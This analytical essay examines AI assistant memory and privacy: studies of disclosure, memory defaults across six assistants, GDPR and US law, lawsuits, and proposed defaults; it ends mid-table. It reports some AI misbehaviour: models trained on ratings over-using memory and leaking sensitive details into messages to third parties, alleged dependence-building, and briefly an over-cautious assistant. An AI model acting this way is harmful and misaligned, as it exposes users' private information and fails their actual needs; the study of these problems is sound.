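In *LLMs for health*, Beets, Jansen and colleagues (2026) used a representative sample of 1,388 Dutch adults to apply the calculus to chatbots. Each person imagined having two conditions, one more sensitive than the other. For example, they might have anaemia and ask a chatbot about their symptoms, or have an eating disorder and upload a psychologist's letter for it to summarise. They then rated the benefits and risks of using the chatbot and how likely they would be to share information such as their medical data.

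Expected benefits predicted willingness to disclose better than expected risks did. People who rated the benefits one standard deviation higher were 0.46 standard deviations more willing to disclose, while those who rated the risks one standard deviation higher were 0.18 standard deviations less willing. Beets and colleagues suggest this is because the benefits are immediate, while some risks are distant or don't affect the user directly, which is close to Acquisti's explanation.

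The questions may partly explain the difference. The risk score averaged ten items from a general list of AI risks, so it may have been a poor match for a question about sharing medical data. Because people rated everything in one sitting, someone who likes chatbots may also have rated both the benefits and their willingness to share highly without weighing benefits against risks.

The sensitivity of the condition made no significant difference to people's willingness to disclose, though they rated the sensitive conditions as harder to discuss. If people weigh risks against benefits, we might expect them to be less willing to disclose an eating disorder than anaemia, since a leak would seem worse. Perhaps they also expected more from the chatbot when talking to a person would be embarrassing, but average ratings of the benefits and risks hardly changed either. People may instead have been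 judging chatbots in general and paying little attention to the condition, perhaps because the illness was only imagined.

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the paradox with a survey of 300 American ChatGPT users. 82% considered conversations with chatbots sensitive or highly sensitive, but 47% had used ChatGPT for advice on health or wellness, and 35% had discussed their personal finances with it. On average, respondents leaned towards disagreeing that their chats would stay private (40 on a scale from 0 to 100). The survey doesn't show how much they revealed, since someone can ask how to lower blood pressure without saying whose it is.

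Tran and colleagues also asked what data people would let a chatbot access in exchange for either more personalised replies or a premium subscription worth $200 a month. The table shows average willingness, where 50 is neutral.

| Data | For personalised replies | For the $200 subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot history | 62.9 | 61.1 |
| Search history | 34.9 | 36.8 |
| Email | 16.6 | 24.7 |
| Device | 21.4 | 26.7 |

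On average, people refused access to their searches, email and devices, even in exchange for the subscription. They did accept access to their chatbot history, the item closest to persistent memory. Individual answers varied widely.

The refusals don't show that people value their email at more than $200 a month. Nobody received a subscription, and only about 2% of the participants were paying for ChatGPT's most expensive plan. A $200 plan may be worth far less than its price to someone who would never buy it. How much people value privacy also depends on how researchers ask. *What is privacy worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2010) found that the order of the options affected people's valuations, and that people valued privacy more when they already had it. Someone might therefore refuse to sell access to their email for a sum they would never pay to protect it.

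Each participant also judged 30 short scenarios in which ChatGPT conversations went to someone else. They found the sharing more acceptable with consent and anonymity, and worried less if someone had removed identifying details. It made no detectable difference whether a hospital or a technology company received the conversations, or whether the purpose was research or advertising. That is surprising if norms depend on the recipient, as contextual integrity holds. It fits better with Culnan and Armstrong's finding that customers respond to fair procedures. But the effects were small. Sharing without telling people lowered the appropriateness rating by about 4 points out of 100, compared with asking for consent in advance.

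### What people think about while they type

Asking people about risk in a survey makes them think about it. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) instead had ten computer science students think aloud while using a copy of ChatGPT, without telling them the study was about privacy. The tasks included summarising emails and searching a housing contract, and the documents contained names, addresses and social security numbers.

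In the first session, eight of the ten students showed no sign of considering privacy and shared most of the sensitive details. One student removed some of them at first but later stopped, and another barely used the chatbot. In the second session, a panel highlighted certain personal details before students sent a message and offered to disguise them. Of the nine students who tried to send such details, three disguised all the highlighted ones, five disguised some, and one sent them all unchanged.

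When they could see the panel, the students reasoned more or less as the calculus predicts. They kept details that the chatbot needed and removed those that seemed irrelevant or especially sensitive, such as social security numbers. They also considered the effort involved, and one said they wouldn't normally disguise anything but did so because the panel made it easy. People may therefore be able to weigh risks but not do so unless prompted.

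This suggests that inattention explains the paradox more simply than present bias does. A person with present bias considers a future harm but gives it too little weight. Judging by what they said aloud, most of the students didn't consider the harm at all until the panel appeared. A well-timed reminder could help with inattention, but someone with strong present bias might read it and press send anyway.

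However, most of the details weren't the students' own, although the researchers encouraged them to treat the data as real. People might be more careful with their own social security numbers. Thinking aloud also leaves out any thoughts people don't put into words. Most students preferred to keep the chatbot's memory on because it made their work easier, but in this copy of ChatGPT "memory" covered only the last seven messages, so we can't tell from their choice how they would feel about a record that lasts for years.

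### Ten small disclosures

A person who considers each disclosure carefully can still end up with a record that does them more harm than good. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each disclosure to an assistant brings a benefit of 5 and a visible harm of 1. It also brings an unseen harm of 1 for each earlier item in the record, because every item can be linked to every other.

| Disclosure | Benefit | Visible cost | Unseen cost | Actual gain | Total so far |
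|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2nd | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 4th | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| 5th | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| 6th | 5 | 1 | 5 | −1 | 9 |
| 9th | 5 | 1 | 8 | −4 | 0 |
| 10th | 5 | 1 | 9 | −5 | −5 |

Ten disclosures bring 50 in benefit and 55 in harm, 45 of which comes from links between disclosures. The person expects to be 40 ahead because each disclosure looks like a gain of 4. In general, n disclosures bring 5n in benefit and n(n + 1)/2 in harm, so each one adds the same benefit but more harm than the one before.

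The fifth disclosure brings no net benefit, and each one after that makes the person worse off, although they remain ahead overall until the ninth. Someone who keeps disclosing until the record as a whole looks harmful will therefore have already made several disclosures that did more harm than good.

Even a perfectly patient person, with no present bias, would disclose too much here, because their comparison leaves out a harm they don't know about. If they knew about it, they would compare the benefit of 5 with the full harm of the next disclosure and stop at the fourth or fifth.

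Acquisti's 2004 paper also includes the idea that linked information is riskier than its separate parts. Acquisti describes how each new detail shrinks the group of people someone can hide among, as with the Berlin data engineer in Garimella's analysis.

The example depends heavily on its assumptions. If each disclosure could be linked to only half of the earlier ones, the total harm from ten disclosures would be 32.5, and they would still be well worth making. Links can also be useful, as when ChatGPT used a traveller's old lab results to recommend an extra vaccination. If every link brought a benefit of 1 as well as a harm of 1, the person would gain the full 40. The harm probably can't keep accelerating, because once a record identifies Dana, another clue can't identify her again.

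Turning off memory wouldn't necessarily remove the risk that users don't see. If the company keeps the transcripts, someone with access to them could still link the details in them. Memory does increase the risk when it leads users to disclose details they would otherwise have withheld, as it did in Kaneko and colleagues' simulations.

### Do people overlook the growing cost?

Some evidence suggests that people handle accumulating risks badly, but little of it is about assistants. Acquisti cites research in which young smokers understood that smoking is dangerous in the long run but didn't fully appreciate how the small risk of each cigarette adds up. People could underestimate the accumulating risk of disclosure the same way, but smokers know how many cigarettes they have had, whereas a person who has used an assistant for a year probably can't list what they have told it.

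Two of the students who thought aloud noticed that details are riskier in combination. One said that "the combination of things" such as a phone number and a date of birth made sharing risky, and concluded that a single type of information was safe. Another left a name out of an insurance document and said, "As long as we just exclude the name, it should be fine." Both were thinking about the document in front of them. If Dana applied the first student's rule to each message, she could follow it every time and still end up with the whole combination in the record.

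Chen and colleagues' interviewees were surprised by their ChatGPT memories, which also fits the idea that people lose track of what they have disclosed. But they may have been surprised that ChatGPT stored anything at all, rather than by what the memories revealed together.

The answers about data access are harder to interpret. People refused to share their email and search history with a chatbot but were willing to share their chat history, even though most considered chats sensitive. They may have overlooked what a long history reveals, or they may have reasonably judged that the company already had their chats and might as well use them to give better answers.

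None of these studies tested whether people consider the risk of their disclosures being linked, so the accumulation example describes a mistake that people could plausibly make but isn't evidence that they make it. A direct test would follow people using an assistant for several weeks. One group would regularly see what their record reveals as a whole, a second would get a general privacy reminder equally often, and a third would see neither. The second group is necessary because the students became more careful as soon as something drew their attention to privacy. If people who saw the whole record disclosed less than those who got the reminder, they had probably been underestimating how much the details reveal together. If the two groups disclosed the same amount, either people had already taken this into account or seeing the whole record made no difference to them.

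## What are the memory defaults today?

Claude, Copilot and Gemini have all turned memory on by default for at least some adult users, and most large assistants save details without being asked. The companies differ more in how they handle sensitive subjects, what they do with a memory when the user deletes the chat it came from, and whether they use memories to help choose advertisements. European law protects people more strongly than American law does against settings they never chose, but it has no specific rule about assistant memory.

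### Six assistants compared

The newest rules are in Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, a help page from November 2026, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). The oldest rules cover Meta AI and Grok, the assistant xAI (2025) described in an FAQ. Meta and xAI may have changed their settings since. A dash means the company's guidance does not settle the point.

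| Assistant | Rules from | On by default? | Saves unprompted? | Temporary chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI, October 2026 | — | Yes | Add nothing to memory, but can use it if the user chooses |
| Claude | Anthropic, November 2026 | Yes, on personal plans | Yes, except sensitive topics | Leave nothing in memory or chat history |
| Gemini | Google, October 2026 | Yes, at UK launch | Yes | Stay out of memory; kept for 72 hours |
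| Copilot | Microsoft, August 2026 | Yes, where available | Yes, except sensitive data | — |
| Meta AI | Meta, 2025 | — | Yes | — |
| Grok | xAI, May 2025 | — | Yes, from past chats | Deleted within 30 days |

The same companies also have different rules on storage, advertising and training.

| Assistant | How long data stays | Advertising | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | No fixed limit for memories; logs of deleted ones up to 30 days | Memories can personalise ads on the Free and Go plans | Chats and memories, unless the user opts out |
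| Claude | Memories outlast deleted chats | No ads, by a pledge of February 2026 | Chats, if the user's settings allow it |
| Gemini | Chats for 18 months, unless the user changes this | Chats don't affect ads | Chats, while "Keep activity" is on |
| Copilot | Chats for 18 months | Memories can personalise ads | Chats, unless the user opts out |
| Meta AI | — | Chats can personalise ads in some regions | Chats |
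| Grok | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | No sale or sharing of data for advertising | Chats, unless the user opts out |

Microsoft's rules on defaults, storage and training come from guidance for the version of Copilot it replaced in August 2026, but its advertising rule is from the new version.

OpenAI explains what ChatGPT does when memory is on, but not whether it is on by default for new accounts. Its help pages also define saved memories differently. *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes them as details that users have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. The main help page also includes details that ChatGPT saves because they seem useful. The audits of ChatGPT histories fit this second definition better, since they found that very few saved memories followed a request.

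Defaults can also change quickly. In August 2026, memory on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans was still off until an owner turned it on. In most organisations created since 31 October, memory is on by default for each member, although members can turn it off.

### Sensitive subjects

Suppose Dana's tiredness turns out to be depression, and she tells her assistant. By default, Claude doesn't save health information or other sensitive topics, such as religion and politics. The first time it declines to save such a detail, it shows her a notice with the option to allow sensitive topics. If she accepts, Claude shows another notice whenever it saves a sensitive detail. If she later withdraws permission, Claude removes the sensitive details it has saved.

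Copilot filters out information about health, political views and personal attributes such as age and race, except in an optional health feature. Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats whenever memory is on, and ChatGPT's memory can include it too.

Claude never saves certain details, such as immigration status, criminal history and financial account numbers, even when asked to. This protects people from a damaging record, but someone applying for a visa has to explain their situation again in each new chat.

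What the filters cover is largely open to interpretation. Neither Anthropic nor Microsoft includes problems like Dana's separation and rent arrears in its examples, though Anthropic's list ends with "other similar areas", which might cover them. A filter may also miss indirect clues like those in Kaneko and colleagues' simulations. The audits covered only ChatGPT, so they don't show how well the filters in Claude and Copilot work.

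### Deleting a chat, a memory or both

If Dana deletes the chat about her late rent, Gemini stops using it to personalise replies. In ChatGPT and Claude, a memory saved from the chat can remain, so she has to delete that too. Claude's older memory system worked more like Gemini's and dropped deleted conversations from its summary. The new system saves separate topics while the user chats, so updates are available in the next conversation, but deleting a chat no longer deletes the topics saved from it.

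Deleting a memory doesn't always delete the conversation it came from. MacRumors' *Grok AI Chatbot Gains Memory Feature for Smarter, Personalized Chats* (2025) reported that telling Grok to "Forget" a chat left the chat in the user's history. Meta AI may still mention a deleted detail if the user has discussed it recently.

Turning memory off also works differently in each assistant. Claude users can pause memory, which keeps the record but stops Claude from using it or adding to it, or reset it, which permanently deletes everything. Copilot used to discard its memories when a user turned personalisation off, but the new app keeps saved memories until the user deletes them separately. When ChatGPT users turn off "Reference chat history", OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days but keeps saved memories.

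Google's human reviewers read a sample of Gemini chats. Google keeps copies of those chats for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, even if the user deletes the originals.

Users can check what an assistant remembers about them more easily than they could a few years ago. Claude lists what it remembers by topic, and Gemini users can ask "What do you know about me?" ChatGPT may also show a list of sources under a reply, such as the past chat or file it drew on. The list partly meets a request from a participant in Taheri and colleagues' interviews, who wanted an assistant to explain where it had got a fact. But OpenAI warns that the list may not show everything that shaped the reply.

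### Memories and advertisements

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, past chats and memories can be used to select ads if personalised ads and memory are both on. Users can turn this off with a separate switch. Personalised ads were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

OpenAI shows advertisers totals such as views and clicks, not chats or memories, and doesn't allow ads next to conversations about health or politics. Dana's assistant could still show her an ad for blackout curtains under a recipe because it remembers her night shifts. The curtain company wouldn't learn about the shifts from OpenAI, but Dana might feel she had mentioned them for a different purpose.

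Microsoft can also use saved memories to personalise ads for people without a Microsoft 365 subscription. Copilot has separate switches for saving memories, personalising ads and sharing information with Microsoft products such as Bing. Someone who turns off only the sharing may wrongly assume that this also turns off personalised ads.

Google uses Gemini chats to train its models while the "Keep activity" setting is on, as it is by default for adults. Google promises to tell users clearly if it starts using the chats for ads.

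### Accounts for minors

Microsoft has the clearest rules for young people. Copilot doesn't use their conversation history to personalise replies or show them personalised ads, though it may show ads related to the current chat. Microsoft also doesn't train its models on data from signed-in users under 18.

OpenAI allows memory on teenagers' accounts and lets a parent or guardian with a linked account manage it. It doesn't show ads to accounts it identifies as minors'. To decide who gets this protection, it considers the age users gave and analyses when they use ChatGPT and the general topics they discuss.

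According to an older Google help page, *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, under-18s can't save personal information for later chats. Anthropic's terms don't allow under-18s to use Claude. In 2025, xAI let 13- to 17-year-olds use Grok with a parent's permission and left parents to choose suitable data settings.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish guidance on how their models should behave, in addition to settings pages that describe what their products do. Since October 2026, OpenAI's Model Spec has grouped its guidance under five values, including human agency, and honesty and transparency. Earlier versions restricted requests for private information about people and, from October 2025, discouraged behaviour that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant.

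Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists privacy among the values Claude should weigh. It also forbids Claude from helping businesses that build on Claude to collect users' data illegally. Under the constitution, Claude should not encourage reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest, but reliance that the person would endorse on reflection is acceptable. This standard resembles the "reflective endorsement" that Akbulut and colleagues propose as a guide for disclosure.

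The specific rules on what an assistant remembers, such as Claude's list of things it never saves, are in the product documentation. The constitution mostly discusses memory as a question about Claude's own nature, not about what Claude should remember about its users. The Model Spec's broad values don't determine what an assistant should remember either. For example, an assistant could respect Dana's agency by remembering her separation, so that she doesn't have to explain it again, or by waiting until she asks it to remember.

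This division matters less than it might seem, because the assistant usually selects what to save. A setting can allow memory, but somebody still has to train or instruct the model to recognise which details Dana would want it to keep.

### Data protection by default in Europe

Article 25 of the GDPR requires companies to ensure that, by default, they process only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. The rule covers how much data they collect, how they use it, how long they keep it and who can access it.

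Whether memory can be on by default depends largely on how the purpose is defined. A company can argue that remembering Dana's shifts is necessary if the purpose is to provide an assistant that knows its user. But if the purpose is to write a letter to her landlord, the assistant needs the details only until it has finished the letter. The narrower purpose seems closer to what Dana asked for, but Article 25 doesn't specify how narrowly to define a purpose.

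A company also needs a legal basis for using personal data, and Google relies on consent for Gemini's memory in the European Union and the United Kingdom. Consent requires a clear affirmative act, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that a pre-ticked box doesn't count, so a memory setting that was already on would not be enough by itself. Yet Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* described memory as "on by default". That is compatible with relying on consent if Google asks users to agree before memory starts working, or if it has changed the setting since the launch.

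Article 9 prohibits companies from processing data about health and other specially protected subjects unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In 2022, the Court of Justice held in a Lithuanian case about published declarations of interests that a partner's name could count as sensitive data because it could reveal someone's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a note that a user needs wheelchair-accessible outings could be sensitive even if it names no medical condition, so a filter that only looks for diagnoses could miss sensitive data.

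People can also demand a copy of their data under Article 15 and, in many circumstances, its deletion under Article 17. The right to a copy extends beyond what the company chooses to show in a memory summary. But the right to deletion has exceptions, and someone like the father of Dana's son may not know that the company has any data about him.

European rules can also affect where companies offer memory. xAI left out the EU and the UK when it launched Grok's memory in April 2025, though MacRumors' report gave no reason.

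### State laws in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law comparable to the GDPR, so protection depends on the state. California lets residents tell many companies to limit their use of sensitive information, but users have to make the request themselves. Colorado and Virginia generally require companies to get consent before processing such information, which is closer to the European approach.

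A New York law in force since November 2025 makes memory part of the definition of an "AI companion". To qualify, a system must simulate a sustained human-like relationship by retaining information from earlier interactions to personalise later ones, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. Dana's assistant remembers her and discusses personal matters, but it probably falls outside the definition because it never asks about her feelings unprompted.

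Companies that offer such companions in New York must have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They must also remind users at least every three hours in a continuing conversation that they are not talking to a human.

California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, covers systems that can sustain a relationship across several interactions, though its definition doesn't mention stored information. It requires similar safety procedures, as well as break reminders for users the company knows are minors. People harmed by violations can sue. Neither law specifies whether memory should be on or off by default, what it may contain or how long it may last.

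### Lawsuits that blame memory

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to create psychological dependence through features including persistent memory, flattery, humanlike mannerisms and constant availability. According to their complaint, memory was on by default, Adam left it on, and ChatGPT used it to build a detailed profile of his personality and beliefs.

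The complaint also alleges that the system had recorded Adam's age and his statement that ChatGPT was his main lifeline, and that OpenAI failed to act on this information. The family claims both that memory deepened the relationship and that its contents should have triggered protection but didn't. These claims are compatible, because a company can use a record to personalise conversations while ignoring the warning signs in it.

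In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It argued that he had misused the product in violation of its terms and had thought about suicide long before he used it, and that ChatGPT had suggested more than 100 times that he seek help. That month, plaintiffs in seven more California lawsuits made related claims and also listed memory among the features they said had fostered dependence. Austin Gordon's family has made a similar allegation.

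OpenAI's current rules address part of the second complaint. OpenAI now lets ChatGPT make limited use of earlier context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, even when memory is off. This could help a user in crisis, but it also means that turning memory off doesn't give users complete control over what ChatGPT consults.

The Raines object to a combination of features, so a court could rule on whether the product is defective without deciding how much memory contributed.

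## Which defaults should an aligned assistant adopt?

An aligned assistant should adopt the memory defaults that its users would endorse if they could see how their disclosures accumulate. That probably means asking users whether they want memory, leaving out sensitive details unless they agree, and seldom bringing up personal facts before they do. Good evidence shows that defaults influence what people choose, but there is much less evidence on which memory defaults people would still approve of a year later.

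Suppose Dana asks her assistant how to request sick leave and mentions that she has depression. Two months later, she asks it for a cover letter for a new job. The advice about sick leave may depend on her illness. The cover letter needs her work history, but a model could easily treat her depression as a helpful explanation for a gap in that history.

### What users would endorse

A default meets the criterion if Dana could see her whole record, what someone could infer from it, who could get hold of it, and how it has helped her, and would still want the assistant to have saved, used or asked for those details. This extends Akbulut and colleagues' idea of reflective endorsement from what people shared to what the assistant did with it.

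A simpler rule would be to follow the preferences users have stated, either in the settings or in conversation. This respects people's decisions, and a company can check whether it has complied. But Dana hasn't said what should happen to most of what she tells the assistant, and a setting she never touched is weak evidence of what she wants.

Another possibility is to do whatever earns the highest helpfulness ratings from users. Ratings are plentiful and reflect real benefits, but people give them before they know how a disclosure will be used. Dana could give the sick-leave advice top marks and still be horrified to find her diagnosis later in a letter to an employer.

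Strict data minimisation would keep only what the current task requires. It is easy to audit and limits the damage from a breach. But it would delete Dana's preference for short letters along with her diagnosis, and she would probably want the assistant to remember the preference.

An obvious weakness of the endorsement criterion is that nobody can observe what Dana would think after a review she never carries out. A company could claim that users would endorse whatever is good for business. People attached to a companion might also endorse a large record partly because the record helped create the attachment.

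Two limits make the criterion harder to abuse. The company should always honour an explicit refusal, even if it predicts that the user would eventually agree. It should also test its predictions by showing real users their own records and asking what they would delete. Without this evidence, minimisation is the safer choice for sensitive details, because Dana can tell the assistant something again if it forgets, but can't undo an employer finding out.

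### Why ratings of single replies can mislead

Developers commonly train assistants on preferences. People or other models compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which reply wins, and further training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If r₁ is the rating of the first reply, r₂ that of the second and so on, this training tries to maximise

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Dana's interests are closer to

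r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T − C(m_T)

where m_T is her record after the last reply and C is the harm she can expect from it. No single rating includes C, so training on ratings gives the assistant no reason to keep the record small.

Ratings can also favour replies that display what the assistant remembers. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tests how assistants use memory by having a judging model compare a reply with one written without memory and check whether the first reply reflects a known preference of the user. This is a sensible test of whether memory works at all, but an assistant that rightly ignored an irrelevant preference would probably fail it.

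Users often prefer replies written without memory. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of replies to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one written with access to their saved memories and one without. When the model had ordinary instructions to use relevant memories, people preferred the reply with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the reply without it in 41.9%. When the model was encouraged to use memories wherever possible, those figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The reply with memory was slightly ahead, at 43.3% to 40.6%, only when the model was told to use memories sparingly.

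In comparisons where people had a clear preference, they chose the reply with memory 45% of the time, while a language model judge chose it 67% of the time and an off-the-shelf reward model 81%. Replies that conspicuously recall a user's past therefore seem more likely to win when models rate them than when the users themselves do.

The researchers selected pairs in which memory had changed the reply substantially, so these percentages don't measure how often memory helps in everyday use. They also told participants to leave out sensitive information, so nobody rated a reply that brought up something like Dana's depression.

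Training can make an assistant use memory in too many contexts. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how a model fine-tuned for helpfulness may volunteer sensitive details where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. *BenchPreS*, which tests messages to third parties, found that models that followed stored preferences more closely also applied them more often where they were inappropriate. For example, an assistant rewarded for remembering that Dana likes jokes may also put jokes in her letter to the bank.

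### On, off or ask?

Defaults matter because many people keep them. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Preselecting an option increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, or by about 27 percentage points in yes-or-no choices. If 40% of users would turn memory on themselves, roughly 67% might keep it when it is on by default.

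That figure is only a rough guide for assistants. The search for studies ended in 2017, years before ChatGPT had memory, and the effects varied widely. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 showed a significant increase, ten showed no significant effect and two showed a decrease. Effects were larger for consumer choices, which are probably the category closest to assistant settings.

Jachimowicz and colleagues also found that defaults had larger effects in studies where people were likely to see the default as a recommendation or as what they already had. The effort of switching made no clear difference, though few of the studies varied it much. An easy-to-find off switch may therefore do little to counteract the default if users think the company has chosen what is best for them.

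Turning memory on by default helps people immediately, including those who type slowly or are tired of explaining a disability. But a record starts to grow before they know it exists. Leaving memory off by default protects people who never look at the settings, though some of them would like to have it.

The assistant could instead require users to choose, with neither option preselected. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) gives figures from an experiment on organ donation in which 82% agreed to donate when that was the default, 79% when they had to choose, and 42% when the default was not to donate. In that case, an off-by-default setting greatly understated how many people would agree if asked. Memory may be different, since people have probably thought less about it than about organ donation.

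Requiring users to choose a memory setting is the best option for a general-purpose assistant. On her first day, Dana can't judge a record that doesn't exist yet, so the assistant should ask again after a few weeks and show her what it has saved. The evidence that the initial setting affects uptake is fairly strong, but the case for asking again rests on the criterion and hasn't been tested directly.

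### Asking before saving sensitive details

People list more kinds of information that an assistant should forget than the law does. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 179 incidents from 146 people who had wanted an AI to forget something. They sorted these into 15 categories, which included familiar ones such as health, finances and religious or political beliefs, as well as negative self-image, emotionally vulnerable moments and tensions with friends or colleagues. The same subject could be harmless or sensitive. For example, someone might let an assistant remember that they work in tech but not that they are secretly looking for another job.

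If an assistant saves such details automatically, it can give better advice later, but people may not realize it has saved them until one resurfaces. If it never saves them, people with lasting conditions have to explain themselves repeatedly. Asking first seems like a fair compromise, but it is hard to choose when to ask. Some of Xu and colleagues' participants had disclosed more than they intended while distressed, short of sleep or drunk. If the assistant interrupted Dana's account of her depression to ask whether it could save the details, she might agree just to get on with the conversation.

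A better default would be to answer her question without saving any sensitive details, and offer to save those details at a calmer moment. Users could also set rules in advance. Xu and colleagues' prototype, FENCE, lets people choose which of the 15 categories to protect, and all are selected at first. If a conversation touches on a protected category, FENCE keeps it out of memory and deletes it after 24 hours, unless the user changes this. Temporary chats offer similar protection, but only to people who foresee that they will say something private.

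In a trial, 15 participants found FENCE more usable and trustworthy than deleting memories afterwards. The trial was a fairly easy test, since all of them had already wanted an AI to forget something, and they worked through an imagined scenario in a single session. FENCE also excludes whole conversations, so the assistant wouldn't remember a harmless preference Dana mentioned in the same chat as her diagnosis.

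### Expiry and separation by topic

Some memories should expire because they stop being true. For *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed users of AI companions. One complained that the AI still brought up a cold from weeks earlier. Another thought that if it had to remember a passing mood at all, "one week is enough". A reasonable default would drop moods after days and task details once the user finishes the task, but keep lasting needs, such as avoiding nuts because of an allergy, until the user changes them.

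Expiry also gives the model fewer chances to make a mistake. In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) gave models an invented person's memories and asked them to write messages to people such as landlords and doctors. When the researchers added facts that didn't belong in a message, GPT-5 revealed more of them, but it got no better at including the facts that did belong. The drawback of expiry is that the assistant sometimes forgets something it will need, and it can't always tell a passing difficulty from a lasting one.

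Separation by topic keeps memories about health, for example, out of conversations about work unless the user connects them. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) proposes grouping memories by domain instead of giving the model one long list.

Dana's case shows why grouping won't always be enough. She mentioned her depression in a conversation about sick leave, which concerns both health and work. If the system files that conversation under work, it can use the diagnosis in her cover letter. Models also struggle to separate details within a topic. When GPT-5 wrote to a university's financial aid office, it shared 81.7% of the financial facts the office needed, but over repeated drafts it also revealed 14.3% of the facts the office didn't need. *PiSAs* (2026), a test of assistants that work with several users, found that assistants had more trouble withholding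 private details that looked relevant to the task. An illness that explains a career gap looks relevant to a cover letter.

### Permission to keep, use and mention

Telling an assistant something doesn't give it permission to use the information however it likes. Guo and colleagues distinguish permission to keep information, to use it in a given situation and to mention it openly. Dana might let the assistant keep her depression diagnosis for sick leave paperwork but not use it in career advice. Or she might let it suggest less stressful jobs as long as it doesn't mention the depression. Being told not to mention something doesn't give the assistant permission to use it covertly because, as Guo and colleagues put it, "Implicit use is still use".

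Their interviews show how an accurate memory can be unwelcome. One companion asked its user "are you okay?" while she was happily singing karaoke, because she had felt low two days earlier. Another user wanted an iced drink, and the AI reminded them not to have anything cold. But people also liked it when a companion returned to a shared topic, such as by asking whether the jasmine they had been making had dried yet.

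Guo and colleagues turned these complaints into a set of instructions called Reconsider. Before using a memory, the model has to check that it is accurate, current and about the right person, and that the user has permitted this use. It then considers whether the reply would be worse without the memory, whether this is the right moment, and whether the memory supports the conclusion drawn from it. One bad night, for instance, isn't enough to conclude that someone is an anxious person. Finally, the model ignores the memory, uses it silently, mentions it or asks permission first. The request mustn't reveal the secret. If Dana's son can see the screen, the model can ask "Should I take anything from our earlier conversations into account?" but not "Should I mention your depression?"

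In tests with 80 invented scenarios and five models, two judging models preferred replies written with Reconsider to those written with a few basic rules. Its wins exceeded its losses by 15 percentage points with one judge and 23 with the other. In a smaller comparison with two of the models, Guo and colleagues removed Reconsider's instructions about memory but kept its general advice on conversation. The full version led this one by only 6 to 8 points, so much of the improvement may have come from the general advice. Judging models may also be a poor guide to what users want from memory.

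The instructions sometimes made the assistant too cautious. One invented user couldn't sleep because of "that thing", and the memory contained two candidates, a delayed project and a lease renewal. The assistant asked what the user meant but didn't suggest either one, which both judges considered worse.

When an assistant is advising the user, a sensible default is to mention a personal fact only if the user has raised it in the current conversation, asks about it, or needs to know that it has affected an important recommendation. In simulations by Kaneko and colleagues, a similar instruction reduced leakage to about the level without memory, with little loss of rated quality, which supports most of this rule. Messages to other people need a stricter rule, because Dana can ignore an awkward reminder but can't take back what an employer has read.

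### Personal follow-up questions

Like a doctor, an assistant has to ask questions to give good advice about a symptom such as tiredness. But each answer can add to the record it keeps of the user, and people find it hard to ignore a question in conversation.

By default, the assistant should ask a personal question only if the answer could change its advice. If Dana wants to know how to request sick leave, the assistant may need to know which country she works in and how long she expects to be away, but not what caused her depression. If she seems to be in danger, it should ask about her safety regardless of what her answers add to the record.

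The assistant should also say why it is asking and that the user can skip the question. Themistocleous and colleagues found that giving a reason can itself lead people to disclose more, so the reason has to be true. "To get to know you better" isn't good enough if the answer goes into an advertising profile. The assistant shouldn't save the answer to memory unless the user has allowed it to save details of that kind.

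Of these choices, follow-up questions have the weakest evidence. In interviews, CareCall users reacted to its questions in opposite ways, and the trials with and without memory didn't isolate the effect of asking them.

### What to show the user

Several of Xu and colleagues' participants didn't know whether an assistant had saved a disclosure, and some who deleted one doubted that it was "truly gone". An assistant should at least show a small notice when it saves something and confirm when it has deleted something. But people stop reading notices that appear too often, and anyone else looking at the screen can read them.

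A list of memories is more informative, but it still leaves users to work out what the entries reveal together. Dana might see "works nights", "on leave since March" and "prefers morning appointments at the clinic" without realising that someone could infer an illness. To meet the criterion, the assistant would need to show likely inferences as well, perhaps in a monthly summary. It should generate them when she opens the summary and then discard them, so that they don't become part of her record.

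Some users will find such a summary disturbing and disclose less. They may be correcting a mistake, but a frightening summary could also discourage disclosures that would help them. The summary should therefore include the benefits, such as the replies in which a memory was useful. The summary's effect on later disclosures is still untested.

### One cover letter, three sets of defaults

The table follows Dana from her question about sick leave to the cover letter. The first set of defaults favours convenience, the second favours strict data minimisation, and the third favours what she would probably endorse.

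| | Remember freely | Keep nothing | Ask and separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | Memory is on | Memory is off | Dana has to choose, and turns it on |
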